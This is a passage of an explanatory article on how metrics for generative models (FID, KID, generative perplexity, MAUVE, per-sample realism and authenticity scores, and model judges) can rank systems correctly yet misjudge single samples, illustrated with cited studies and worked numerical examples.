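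Averaged FID ranks the useless generator first because the pooled data vary more than either hospital's data. Each hospital's data have a standard deviation of 0, but the pooled data have a standard deviation of 1 because the hospitals differ from each other. A generator that reproduces this variation therefore looks too varied when compared with either hospital alone.

KID escapes the problem because it is a squared distance between two averages in a suitable feature space. Let g be the generator's average there, mᵢ the average at hospital i and m the average of the pooled data. For hospitals of equal size, a rule familiar from centres of gravity says that

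mean of ‖mᵢ − g‖² = ‖m − g‖² + mean of ‖mᵢ − m‖²

The last term measures how much the hospitals differ from each other and does not depend on the generator. Averaging therefore adds the same amount to every generator's score (4 in the table) and does not change the ranking. The same is true for hospitals of unequal size if the average is weighted by size.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with images of faces. They simulated six clients, each with a collection of similar-looking faces, and tested two generators that differed greatly in variety. The averaged FIDs were almost identical, at 195.04 and 195.37, but the generators scored 100.49 and 190.93 on the pooled images. In another experiment, they made a generator collapse by switching its training data to a single image. Pooled FID and both versions of KID showed the collapse, but averaged FID did not.

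The simulated clients were extreme, with little variety within each collection and large differences between collections, so the problem would be less serious for hospitals with similar patients. No way of combining the hospitals' FIDs can always recover the pooled ranking, but the hospitals could report their means and covariances instead. Those are enough to calculate the pooled FID exactly, though they disclose more about the patients than a single score does.

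### Generative perplexity and MAUVE

For text, a common score is generative perplexity. A fixed language model, usually the old GPT-2 Large, reads the generated text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word). If G is the generator, R(X) the probability that the scoring model gives to a text X, and L the length of the texts, then

generative perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · E[log R(X)]), with X drawn from G

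A value of 20 means the scoring model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Researchers rely on this score for them because their ordinary perplexity generally cannot be calculated exactly.

Apart from the final exponential, generative perplexity is a decomposable metric, an average of one score per text. It therefore has a perverse best case. The generator with the lowest possible perplexity always writes the one text that the scoring model considers most probable. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, make the reason explicit by splitting the average:

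E[−log R(X)] = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

The entropy H(G) measures how varied the generator's texts are, and KL(G‖R) measures how far their distribution is from the scoring model's. The score is their sum, and lower is better, so a generator can improve its score by producing less varied text as well as by producing more realistic text.

They then built four generators that involve no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens, beginning with a comma, "the" and a full stop, and produces the same text every time. Researchers usually guard against repetitive text by also reporting unigram entropy, which measures the variety of tokens within each text, but this generator scores very well on that too.

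| Source of text | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Unigram entropy (higher is more varied) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Fixed cycle of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The nonsense probably scores well because it repeats after 400 tokens, and language models are good at predicting repetition. On a second dataset of shorter texts, text that repeated every 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, far better than real text's 56.9.

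MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a set of generated texts with a set of human texts. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups. This yields two histograms, which show how often human and generated texts fall into each group. MAUVE then measures how far each histogram is from various blends of the two and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. The score is lower if the generator produces texts unlike any in the human set, or if it never produces some kinds of text that humans write.

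Like FID, MAUVE depends on its feature extractor. Franca and Tong found that MAUVE and three similar measures ranked generators almost identically when they used the same extractor, but changing the extractor moved one model from second place to ninth. They recommend reporting several scores based on different extractors, along with separate checks on variety. This is needed for trained models as well as artificial generators. Of the trained models they tested on web text, CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity but the worst average rank on the measures that compare whole sets.

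### Human judgments and practical use

FID can disagree with people about which generators produce the most realistic images. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) tested FID on 41 image generators. More than 1,000 participants made 207,000 judgments of whether single images were real or fake, and the researchers ranked each generator by how often people misjudged its images. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, were the most convincing on three of the four datasets. FID often ranked them below GANs, an older type of generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or fake.

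Stein and colleagues checked whether the GANs scored better because their images were more varied, which judgments of single images don't capture. They found that variety did not explain the disagreement. The main cause was the features from the Inception network, more than the distance formula applied to them. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without labels, largely brought the Fréchet distance into line with human judgment.

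Another problem with FID was that, by 2026, many image generators scored better than real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that held-out ImageNet photographs score 1.68 against the training photographs, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower. A generator trained directly on FID reached 0.72. Yet people shown pairs of images still preferred the real photographs to images from the strongest generator tested.

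One study trained copies of the same generator to minimize the Fréchet distance under different feature extractors. The copy with the lowest FID, 0.81, did not make the best-looking images. Training with SigLIP2, a newer extractor, worsened FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but improved the structure of objects and more than halved a combined score based on six extractors. A difference between FIDs of 1.2 and 0.9 may now reflect how well a generator suits Inception, the network FID uses to extract features, more than the quality of its images.

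FID can also mislead people who want synthetic images for a practical purpose. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used generated images of the retina as extra training data for medical software. In one experiment, they took ten successive versions of a GAN, whose FID improved from 176 to 17 during training. They added each version's synthetic images of eyes with glaucoma to a training set that had few real ones, trained two classifiers on each mixture, and measured how well these detected glaucoma in real eyes.

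The versions with better FIDs tended to produce worse classifiers. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between FID and the classifiers' performance was 0.69, where −1 would have been ideal, which means FID put about 38 of the 45 pairs of versions in the wrong order. Six related metrics did about as badly, including KID and one that used a network trained specifically on retinal images.

For two diffusion models, Wu and colleagues found no significant relation in either direction. This is weak evidence, because they had only seven versions of each model, too few for a correlation weaker than about 0.7 to be significant. Their GAN result, though striking, comes from a single training run. As a possible cause, they suggest that the later images were less varied or included too few difficult cases. Even so, a hospital that wants synthetic scans for training should train a model on them and test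 it, instead of choosing a generator by FID.

### The case for FID

Much of this criticism faults FID for failing at tasks it was not designed for. Heusel and colleagues introduced it to evaluate GANs, as a more consistent alternative to the Inception Score, an earlier metric based on how confidently a classifier recognizes the generated images. To compare models, a metric only has to rank them correctly. The generator with 1% of its outputs at 5 would be unacceptable for a pharmacy, but a developer may reasonably consider it about as far from finished as the one with a small constant error.

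FID can also detect a generator that only makes copies of one flawless portrait, which no average of item scores can do. Franca and Tong point out that repeating the best-scoring output maximizes every such average. This applies to human ratings and model judges as well as perplexity. In their tests, three of four model judges correctly ranked the nonsense generators below every trained model, but a judge that reads one text at a time could not have detected that the cycle of 400 tokens never changes.

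When Chen removed two of the ten classes from a set of real image features, a test based on FID detected the loss in 93% of trials with only 200 samples. A test based on density, a score that averages how closely real images surround each generated one, detected it in 6%, about the rate of false alarms. The remaining images were all real, so checking them one at a time could not reveal that classes were missing.

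FID also worsened, from 6.0 to 57.9, when Chen restricted a face generator to increasingly typical faces, using 5,000 images per set. It should worsen when variety disappears. Sample precision, the share of generated images that fall within the real data's range, rose from 0.82 to 0.96, so by that measure the generator would have seemed to improve. FID's poor record of detecting lost variety in small samples is therefore a reason to use more images rather than abandon the metric.

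Researchers who design proteins adopted a version of FID for this reason. Their usual item score, designability, checks whether a proposed structure could plausibly fold. A generator can score well by producing mostly helices, which are easy to fold, and neglecting beta sheets, another common structure. Protein FID compares the generated structures with real ones as a set and was meant to expose this. Lee and Kim examined a generator that left beta sheets out of 58% of its structures. Protein FID did find a large gap, but only 5.5% of it lay along the direction that separates helices from sheets. About two thirds came from the structures being too regular and idealized, so the high score mostly measured something other than the missing sheets.

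## Scoring a single generated sample

A hospital that already has a generator of synthetic patient records may want to keep the good records and throw away the bad ones. FID cannot help with this, but some other ways of comparing two distributions do break down into scores for single samples. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If g(x) is the probability that the generator produces x, and r(x) is the probability of x in the real data, then

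KL(G‖R) = E[log(g(x)/r(x))], with x drawn from G

Each sample contributes the logarithm of a *density ratio*, g(x)/r(x). The logarithm is positive if the generator produces such samples too often and negative if it produces them too rarely. The table shows a hypothetical generator that makes three kinds of record.

| Kind of record | Share of real data | Share of generator's output | Log ratio | Chance of keeping it |
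|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common illness | 89% | 80% | −0.11 | 56% |
| Rare illness | 10% | 5% | −0.69 | 100% |
| Garbled | 1% | 15% | 2.71 | 3% |

The average of the log ratios, weighted by the generator's shares, is 0.29, which is the KL divergence. The last column uses the same ratios for *rejection sampling*, which keeps each record with a probability proportional to r(x)/g(x), scaled so that the highest probability is 100%. Out of 1,000 generated records, it keeps about 445 with a common illness, 50 with a rare one and 5 garbled ones, which matches the proportions in the real data. Anyone who knew the density ratio could therefore correct this generator completely by discarding half its output.

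The ratio does not measure a record's quality, though. The filter discards 44% of the common-illness records, even though nothing is wrong with them, because the rare-illness records are even scarcer. A record's score would also change if the generator changed, even if the record stayed the same.

Nobody knows either probability for images or patient records, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples can estimate their ratio. If a perfect classifier gave a sample a probability D of being real, r(x)/g(x) would equal D/(1 − D). But the filter scales every ratio by the largest one, which belongs to samples that the generator rarely makes, so the classifier has few examples to learn from. No filter can add a kind of record that the generator never produces. Most per-sample scores estimate whether a sample lies in a region where real data are found, which is easier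 than estimating the ratio.

### Sample precision and recall

The usual version of sample precision, from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues in 2019, uses a ball around each real sample in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to that sample's k-th nearest real neighbour. A generated sample passes if it falls inside at least one ball, and sample precision is the share of generated samples that pass. With a fixed set of real data, the metric is decomposable, and the individual passes and failures can be used to filter generated samples.

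For sample recall, the balls instead surround the generated samples, and each real sample gets a mark. Recall is also an average, but of marks for real samples, so it can't show which generated sample to discard.

A single outlier among the real samples can make the test unreliable. Suppose the real values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and k is 1. The ball around 100 extends to its nearest neighbor, 4, so it covers everything from 4 to 196. A generated value of 50 then passes, although the nearest real value is 46 away.

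*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reports that a weak generator scored 2.47 on density in a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Density counts how many real photographs' balls each generated image falls into and divides by k. A perfect generator normally scores about 1. Most real photographs had no generated image in their balls, but four had more than 10,000 each, including a toy ship on a stand and a horse that seemed to have two legs. When Salvy and colleagues limited the size of the balls, the generator's score dropped to 0.00.

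### α-precision and β-recall

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* handles outliers by separating typical real data from unusual data. For a fraction α, such as 0.9, the α-support is the smallest region that contains that fraction of the real data. α-precision (P_α) is the share of generated samples that fall inside it. To find the region, the researchers train a network to pack the real data into a sphere, with typical samples near the centre. They then take the ball around the centre that contains a fraction α of the real samples. β-recall is the share of real samples that are close to at least one generated sample from the most typical fraction β.

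A perfect generator does not get an α-precision of 1. Since 90% of real samples lie in the 0.9-support, 90% of its samples should too, and a higher share means that the generator avoids unusual cases. The researchers therefore calculate P_α for every α and summarize the result as

1 − 2∫|P_α − α| dα

which is 1 for a perfect match. They prove that the α-precision and β-recall curves are both ideal only if the generated and real distributions are identical. Ordinary sample precision and recall can both be perfect for a generator that makes mostly exotic cats when the real data are mostly tabbies and calicos, as long as it makes some of each.

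They also tested the metrics on handwritten digits, gradually replacing the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros. Ordinary precision and recall did not change until only zeros were left. The β-recall summary fell steadily, while the α-precision summary stayed the same, as it should, because every image was still a good digit.

Using α-precision to filter samples can lower the metric's summary score. Suppose someone takes a perfect generator, whose samples are all as good as real data, and discards every sample outside the 0.9-support. P_α is then α/0.9 up to α = 0.9 and 1 after that. The area between this curve and the ideal one is 0.05, so the summary score falls from 1 to 0.9.

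### Authenticity

A generator can get excellent precision and recall by copying its training data. The authenticity test checks each generated record for this. It finds the closest training record, then finds that training record's own nearest neighbour in the training data. If the generated record is at least as close to the training record as that neighbour is, the test marks it as a copy.

This test will catch exact copies and copies with very little noise, but it will also flag many entirely new records. Suppose the records have only one variable, and a new record lands at random between two old ones. The test flags it unless the gap on the far side of its nearest neighbour is smaller than both gaps beside the new record. Each of the three gaps is equally likely to be the smallest, so the test flags two thirds of new records. With more variables, the share falls towards one half. A perfect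 generator that copies nobody would therefore score only about 33 to 50% for authenticity. The paper takes a score of 0.4 to mean that 60% of patients may have personal information exposed, but a generator that exposes no one could get the same score.

The score is more useful for comparing generators. In the 2020 Hide-and-Seek competition, teams produced synthetic intensive-care data based on records from an Amsterdam hospital, and the organizers judged the 16 entries by how well predictive models trained on them performed. The winning team had added random noise to real patients' records. Its data also had competitive precision and recall, but their authenticity was among the lowest. A doctor reading the records one at a time would have had no reason to object, because they looked realistic and were almost the same as real patients' records.

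### Auditing COVID-19 records

The paper proposes *auditing* generated samples by discarding every one that fails the precision or authenticity test. An auditor with access to the generator can keep drawing samples until enough pass.

The researchers tried this on a Brazilian database of 99,557 COVID-19 patients. They trained four generators on it and used each one's synthetic records to train a model to predict which patients would die. Choosing a generator by ordinary sample precision led to a predictive model with an AUC of 0.55 on real patients, barely better than chance. Choosing by the summary of α-precision led to an AUC of 0.79. FID also ranked the four generators correctly, so this choice did not require a per-sample metric.

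Auditing required a score for each record. When the researchers used these scores to filter the records from the best generator, the predictive model's AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, a statistically significant but small gain. The overall AUC doesn't show whether predictions improved for patients with unusual conditions, whose records such a filter is most likely to remove.

Auditing resembles rejection sampling, but it accepts or rejects each sample outright instead of accepting it with some probability. In the invented example above, a perfect yes-or-no filter would remove all the garbled records and no others. Rare illnesses would then make up 6% of the remaining records, still well short of the real 10%.

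### Conditions that nobody has measured

Scientists sometimes want to generate samples of something for which they have no real data. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) uses RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of four cell types under 1,138 gene-silencing treatments. A biologist may want to simulate one of the 4,552 combinations before paying for an experiment, but computing FID or KID would require real images of that combination.

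The *trust score* of Demirel and colleagues needs only real images of combinations other than the one requested. The score is T = R + F, and lower is better. The realism term R measures how far an image's features are from the average of all real images, adjusted for how much real images vary in each direction. For each requested attribute, such as the cell type, the faithfulness term F takes the squared distance to the average of real images with the requested value and subtracts the squared distance to the closest average for any other value. The difference is negative if the image is closer to the requested value's average than to any other. Demirel and colleagues scale both terms by their usual spread in real images and average F over the attributes. A sharp image of the wrong cell type has a good R but a bad F, while a blurry image of the right type may have a bad R but a good F.

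They also show that no score of this kind can certify that an image is fully faithful to an unseen combination. Suppose a treatment makes three types of cell swell, and nobody has tried it on a fourth. The existing data are consistent with the fourth type swelling or bursting, so any score based on them gives an image of swollen cells the same value in either case, although the image is right in only one. Better features or more images of the first three types would not help. Determining whether the image is right would require an experiment or an assumption about how the fourth type relates to the others.

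Single attributes are easier to score. Suppose faces have four yes-or-no attributes, including glasses and a smile, which makes 16 combinations. Five combinations are enough to separate the attributes' effects: a reference face with none of the attributes and four faces that each add one. A score can then show whether a face is closer to "glasses" than to "no glasses", at least for faces that otherwise resemble the reference. If the data contained only faces with either none or all four of the attributes, nobody could tell which attribute caused which difference.

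Demirel and colleagues trained three generators on these five combinations from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and generated images of all 16. They set the cutoff so that 95% of real training images would pass. The filter kept 55 to 59% of the generated faces. The kept faces had a KID 39 to 44% lower than random subsets of the same size, after subtracting the KID between two sets of real images. On RxRx1, the improvement was similar, at 39 to 42%, but the filter kept only 4 to 6% of the images. A biologist who wanted 100 accepted images would have to generate roughly 1,600 to 2,300. Some of that computation is avoidable, because a version of the score works on unfinished images. On CelebA, this version improved KID by 33% when applied after a third of the generation steps.

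For two of the three generators, the trust score and the KID used features from the same network, DINOv3, so agreement between them is less surprising. Demirel and colleagues therefore also measured the cells with CellProfiler, a program that records properties such as shape and texture. For unseen combinations, filtering reduced the images' excess distance from real cells by 18 to 29%, though for one generator the reduction could have been due to chance. In one case, filtering also introduced a bias. The vertical position of the brightest point in the cells had almost no correlation with the real pattern before filtering (0.005) but a negative correlation afterwards (−0.475).

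The choice of features can reverse the ranking. With DINOv3, the correlation between a combination's average trust score and its KID was 0.93. With OpenPhenom, which a biologist might reasonably expect to be the safer choice because it was trained on microscope images, the correlation was −0.54, so combinations with worse images tended to get better scores. OpenPhenom's features distinguish cell types about as well as DINOv3's, but most of their variation within a type lies in about 4 of 2,304 dimensions, which distorts the distances.

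Demirel and colleagues also tried simpler scores, including one based on the nearest real neighbours. At the same cutoff, nearly every image passed, so these scores improved nothing. But the nearest-neighbour score ranked the combinations about as well as the trust score did, so a stricter cutoff might have made it useful too.

### Latent density and anomaly scores

Image generators usually start from a list of numbers called a latent code. Xu and colleagues score the code z_g of a new image by how close it is to the codes z₁, …, z_n of n training images:

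D(z_g) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖z_g − zᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The score is high if the generator's training data contains many similar images, and σ determines how close a training image must be to count. The score doesn't require an outside feature extractor and can be computed before the image is generated. With one diffusion model, generating an image took 29 seconds, and scoring its code took about a hundredth of a second.

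Hwang and colleagues compute an anomaly score for a finished image by measuring how its features respond to two kinds of disturbance. They first add random noise in small equal steps and measure how sharply the features change direction. The features of real images tend to change direction more sharply. They then look for the tiny pixel changes that move the features most. These changes tend to move the features of generated images further, and they have the most effect in the parts of a picture that look wrong, such as a badly formed chin.

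Both groups checked their scores against people's opinions. Xu and colleagues showed 12 people two sets of nine images with different scores, and 11 of them found the higher-scoring set more realistic. That is encouraging, but comparing sets doesn't show how often the score is right about two individual images. Hwang and colleagues tested this more directly by asking whether single images looked natural. They report that their score matched the answers better than the older realism and rarity scores did. In one example, an unnatural face was the most ordinary of its group according to the rarity score.

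Hwang and colleagues' averages also show that a clear difference between populations can be of little use for judging a single image. On CIFAR-10, with one feature extractor, the pixel changes moved the features of real images by 24.56 on average and those of generated images by 24.98. With 10,000 generated images, the difference is highly significant, but a gap of less than 2% would seldom be enough to tell whether a particular image is generated. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the averages were 11.73 for real images and 15.80 for generated ones.

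The two methods are likely to disagree about unusual images that are well made. Among generated images of breast tissue, those with the lowest latent density were mostly blank but looked no worse than the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that blank images are rare in the training data but easy to generate. Someone who used latent density to remove defective images would have removed these because they were uncommon.

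### Typical is not the same as correct

Most of these scores are higher for samples that resemble a lot of real data, but such samples can still be wrong. A synthetic record that gives a patient the usual dose of a drug looks typical even if the patient has kidney disease and should get half as much. Conversely, a correct record of a rare disease may look like an error.

Suppose 3% of real patients have a rare disease and all of them lie among the least typical 5% of the data. A generator makes 10,000 records, of which 9,000 are sound records of common diseases, 300 are sound records of the rare one and 700 are defective. A filter that accepts only the region with the densest 95% of real data removes all the defective records, but also all 300 records of the rare disease and about 200 sound records of common diseases. Sample precision rises from 93% to 100%. The synthetic data no longer include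 any patients with the rare disease, but sample recall may drop by as little as 3 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as an acceptable loss.

Xu and colleagues found that keeping only the generated images with the highest latent density gave high sample precision but low recall, and that including more images lowered precision and raised recall. They warn that their score can undervalue images of rare animal species and uncommon medical conditions. They suggest using a smaller σ, so that a small cluster of similar training images is enough for a good score, and found that this improved recall.

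Salvy and colleagues examined *truncation*, which makes a GAN start from latent codes closer to the average. For bedroom images, moderate truncation improved both realism and coverage of the real data. Stronger truncation improved realism further but reduced coverage, because many real images no longer had any generated images near them. So a little filtering may not reduce coverage, but an evaluator who looks only at realism will not notice when more filtering does.

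One easy precaution is to run the filter on real records from each group that matters. In the example above, the filter would reject 5% of real records overall, as intended, but every record with the rare disease.

### How the metrics did on simple tests

If these scores are used to decide which samples to keep, they should at least work on simple artificial data where the right answer is obvious. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) collected 14 tests on such data, many from papers that had criticized particular metrics, and derived 30 pass-or-fail checks from them. They applied the checks to six metrics of realism, including sample precision, density and α-precision, and six of diversity. Two of the three researchers had helped develop α-precision and β-recall.

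Density did best, passing 18 of the 30 checks, while ordinary sample precision and the summary of α-precision passed 11 each. The diversity metrics passed between 9 and 13. Not every check matters for every use, and Räisä and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect metric can be useful. But they argue that real data probably contain several of these difficulties at once, so a metric that fails on one may give no useful information. They conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another. For example, in 64 dimensions the summary of α-precision could not get much above 0.5 even for ideal data, while in fewer dimensions 0.5 indicates bad data.

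No metric could reliably detect a large difference in one variable among many identical ones, a failure that is especially serious for anyone judging single records. Suppose records have 64 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two ordinary records averages 128, with a standard deviation of about 23. If one measurement, such as a drug dose, is wrong by five standard deviations, this adds about 25, which is little more than ordinary chance variation. Yet the error would be obvious to anyone who looked at the dose, and a simple check on the range of each variable would catch it.

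Salvy and colleagues developed two metrics in response. The first, Clipped Density, prevents very good samples from making up for bad ones. In their example, two generated samples score 1.5 under ordinary density and a third, far from all real data, scores 0. The average is 1, as if all three were good. Clipped Density limits each sample's score to 1, so the average becomes ⅔. It also limits the size of the balls around real outliers and divides the result by the score of real data. The second metric, Clipped Coverage, gives each real sample a score of at most 1, based on the number of generated samples in its ball. It then adjusts the total so that it falls in proportion to the share of bad samples.

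Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 checks, only one more than density. Clipped Coverage passed 14, or 18 if one accepts Salvy and colleagues' objections to four of its failures. Two of those failures were narrow, with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 against a required minimum of 0.95. In the other two, the metric failed because it fell when a generator wasted samples on invented categories, though a coverage metric arguably should fall in that case. Neither new metric passed the test in which only one of many variables differed.

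Their main advantage is a clearer scale. A score of 0.4 means that a set is as good as a mixture of 40% real samples and 60% bad ones. The best score any generator achieved on CIFAR-10 was about 0.4. A generator of chest X-rays scored 0.06 for realism and 0.03 for coverage, and Salvy and colleagues conclude that it is not ready for medical use. That seems reasonable, although the features came from a network trained mainly on ordinary photographs.

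The score of 0.4 may reflect many images that are slightly off, so it does not mean that 60% of them are defective. The scale also assumes that bad samples lie far from all real data. Salvy and colleagues tested the scale with images of random noise, but a patient record with one wrong dose could lie close to real records and count as entirely good.

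## Testing whether a judge that ranks systems can judge single outputs

Closeness to real data is weak evidence that a chatbot's answer is correct or helpful. Developers often use a model judge to assess this, and they usually trust it because it ranks systems in much the same order as people do. But as with BLEU, ranking systems accurately doesn't show that the judge's verdicts on single outputs are right.

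### Two kinds of agreement

Suppose several systems answer the same prompts, and both a judge and some people assess every answer. *System-level agreement* is how closely the judge's ranking of whole systems matches the human ranking. To measure it, an evaluator averages each system's scores over all the prompts and checks, for every pair of systems, whether the judge and the people put the two in the same order. If the orders match for C pairs and differ for D, and there are no ties, Kendall's τ is

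τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

*Item-level agreement* is how often the judge's verdict on a single output or comparison matches the human verdict. Some verdicts match by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's κ, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict.

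Suppose system A's output is better than system B's in 60% of comparisons, and a judge is right 60% of the time, with random errors. The judge picks A when A is better and the verdict is right (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%) or when B is better and the verdict is wrong (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), so it picks A 52% of the time. Over 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point, so 52% is four standard errors from a tie. The judge almost certainly ranks the systems correctly, although about 4,000 of its verdicts are wrong and its κ is only 0.19.

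In general, if A's true win rate is w and the judge's accuracy is a, then

reported win rate − ½ = (2a − 1)(w − ½)

Random errors shrink A's lead, here to a fifth of its true size, but they can't reverse it as long as the judge does better than chance. The smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. With a perfect judge, only about 400 would give the same confidence.

Bias, by contrast, can reverse a ranking. A second judge might correctly give B every comparison it should win but, because of a bias toward B's style, also give B a quarter of the comparisons that A should win. This judge would be right 85% of the time and have a κ of 0.71. It would report a win rate of 45% for A, which over 10,000 comparisons is ten standard errors on the wrong side of a tie. More comparisons would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

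The ranking depends on how many more errors go against a system than in its favour. A's true win rate is 10 points above a tie. The random judge errs against A in 24% of comparisons and in A's favour in 16%, a net loss of 8 points, so A stays ahead. The biased judge errs in only 15% of comparisons, but always against A, so A loses 15 points and falls behind. Adding more judges doesn't help if they share the bias.

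It also matters which comparisons a judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons. The rankings were much worse when the errors fell on pairs that differed greatly in quality than when they fell on near ties. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. It gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

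1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by |θᵢ − θⱼ|, which is close to zero when the two systems are nearly tied. The paper concludes that item-level agreement is a poor guide for choosing a judge to rank systems.

Their results with real judges show that a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee reliable individual judgments either. They had small language models compare school texts that teachers had already compared for ease of understanding. When they swapped the order of the two texts, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text only 22% of the time. Its ranking of the texts still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which chose the same text 78% of the time. A publisher could use Gemma's ranking to sort a library roughly by difficulty, but its choice between any two books would mostly depend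 on which came first.

### The history of BLEU

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem long before model judges existed. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists how the inventors of various text metrics first tested them. The inventors of ROUGE, a score for summaries similar to BLEU, checked only the averages for whole systems, as BLEU's inventors had.

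The field's annual conference later began testing metrics at both the system and sentence levels. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) cites the 2018 results for translation into English, where BLEU correlated with human scores at above 0.9 across systems but below 0.5 across single sentences.

Averaging alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric's error on one sentence has a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the metric and the systems' true quality would be about 0.2 if each system translated one sentence, and 0.99 if each translated 1,000.

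That works only if the errors don't depend on the system. Wei notes that BLEU was known to agree poorly with human judgments of rule-based translation programs, and that leaving these programs out of the tests raised the reported correlations.

Some sentence-level BLEU scores were badly wrong. In one of Wei's examples, a program translating a short Chinese sentence meaning "Lanzmann wrote" left the name in Chinese characters and translated only the verb. People gave this one of the worst scores, but its BLEU was 0.71, because the verb and the full stop matched the reference. A good translation of a sentence about two power plants closing got 0.07, because it used different words from the reference. Very high BLEU scores almost always belonged to good translations, but the scores of bad and average translations overlapped heavily.

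The high correlations across systems had a weakness too, because many of the comparisons were easy. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that researchers test metrics on systems of very different quality and then use them to compare systems that are nearly equal. In the papers they surveyed, a new summarization system typically improved on earlier ones by 0.5 ROUGE points. For systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE rankings had almost no correlation with human rankings. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a 2025 paper on evaluating search engines, describes it as an open question whether model judges can detect small differences between strong systems.

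### How to measure agreement on single sentences

Different ways of calculating a correlation for single sentences can give quite different results. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) compared several in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, using English-to-German translations from 2024. One method pools all the translations and calculates a single correlation. Another calculates a correlation among the translations of each source sentence and averages the results. Their own method pools the differences in score between translations of the same sentence and correlates them with the differences in human scores.

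*Sentinel* metrics, included as a check, are given too little information to judge a translation properly. One receives only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score.

| Method | XCOMET, a leading metric | BLEU | Sentinel that sees only the source | Sentinel that sees only the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All translations pooled | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
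| Averaged over source sentences | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Pooled differences | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

When all translations are pooled, the sentinel that is given no translations beats BLEU by predicting which source sentences are hard to translate. DiIanni and Deutsch treat this as a flaw in the method, and it is one for anyone choosing between two translations of the same sentence. But the right method depends on what the scores are for, and knowing which sentences are hard helps someone deciding which translations to send to a human reviewer, just as the topic label helped the filter for wrong drug doses.

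A reasonable method should also rank a second group of human raters above any automatic metric. DiIanni and Deutsch tested this on data from 2023 with two further rounds of human ratings. Pooled differences ranked these two rounds first and second. A popular alternative, which counts how many pairs of translations a metric orders correctly, ranked them only fifth and eighth. One drawback of pooled differences is that a single extreme score can distort the result.

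### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

By 2026 many researchers believed that model judges, like BLEU, ranked systems well but disagreed with people on single items. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this against criteria they had registered in advance. They took 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sends a request, sees answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one. The battles involved nine systems and 33 pairings. Five judges from three companies compared the same answers, once in each order. If a judge chose different systems in the two orders, Han and Kim counted a tie.

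The median κ was predicted to be below 0.6 and was 0.22. The median τ was predicted to be above 0.8 but was 0.67, with values ranging from 0.17 to 0.89.

| Judge | κ with the votes | τ with the voters' ranking | System pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
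| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Of the 23 pairings in which the voters had a statistically significant favourite, the last column counts only those in which the judge also had one.

Flash-Lite and Haiku are real examples of the 52% calculation. If voters chose the left and right answers equally often, Flash-Lite's verdict matched the vote in only about 60% of battles, yet its ranking was close to the voters'. The sample included no tied votes, so every tie a judge declared counted as a mismatch. A developer could have relied on either judge to find out which of the nine systems users liked best, but could not have used either to predict with much confidence which answer a particular user would choose.

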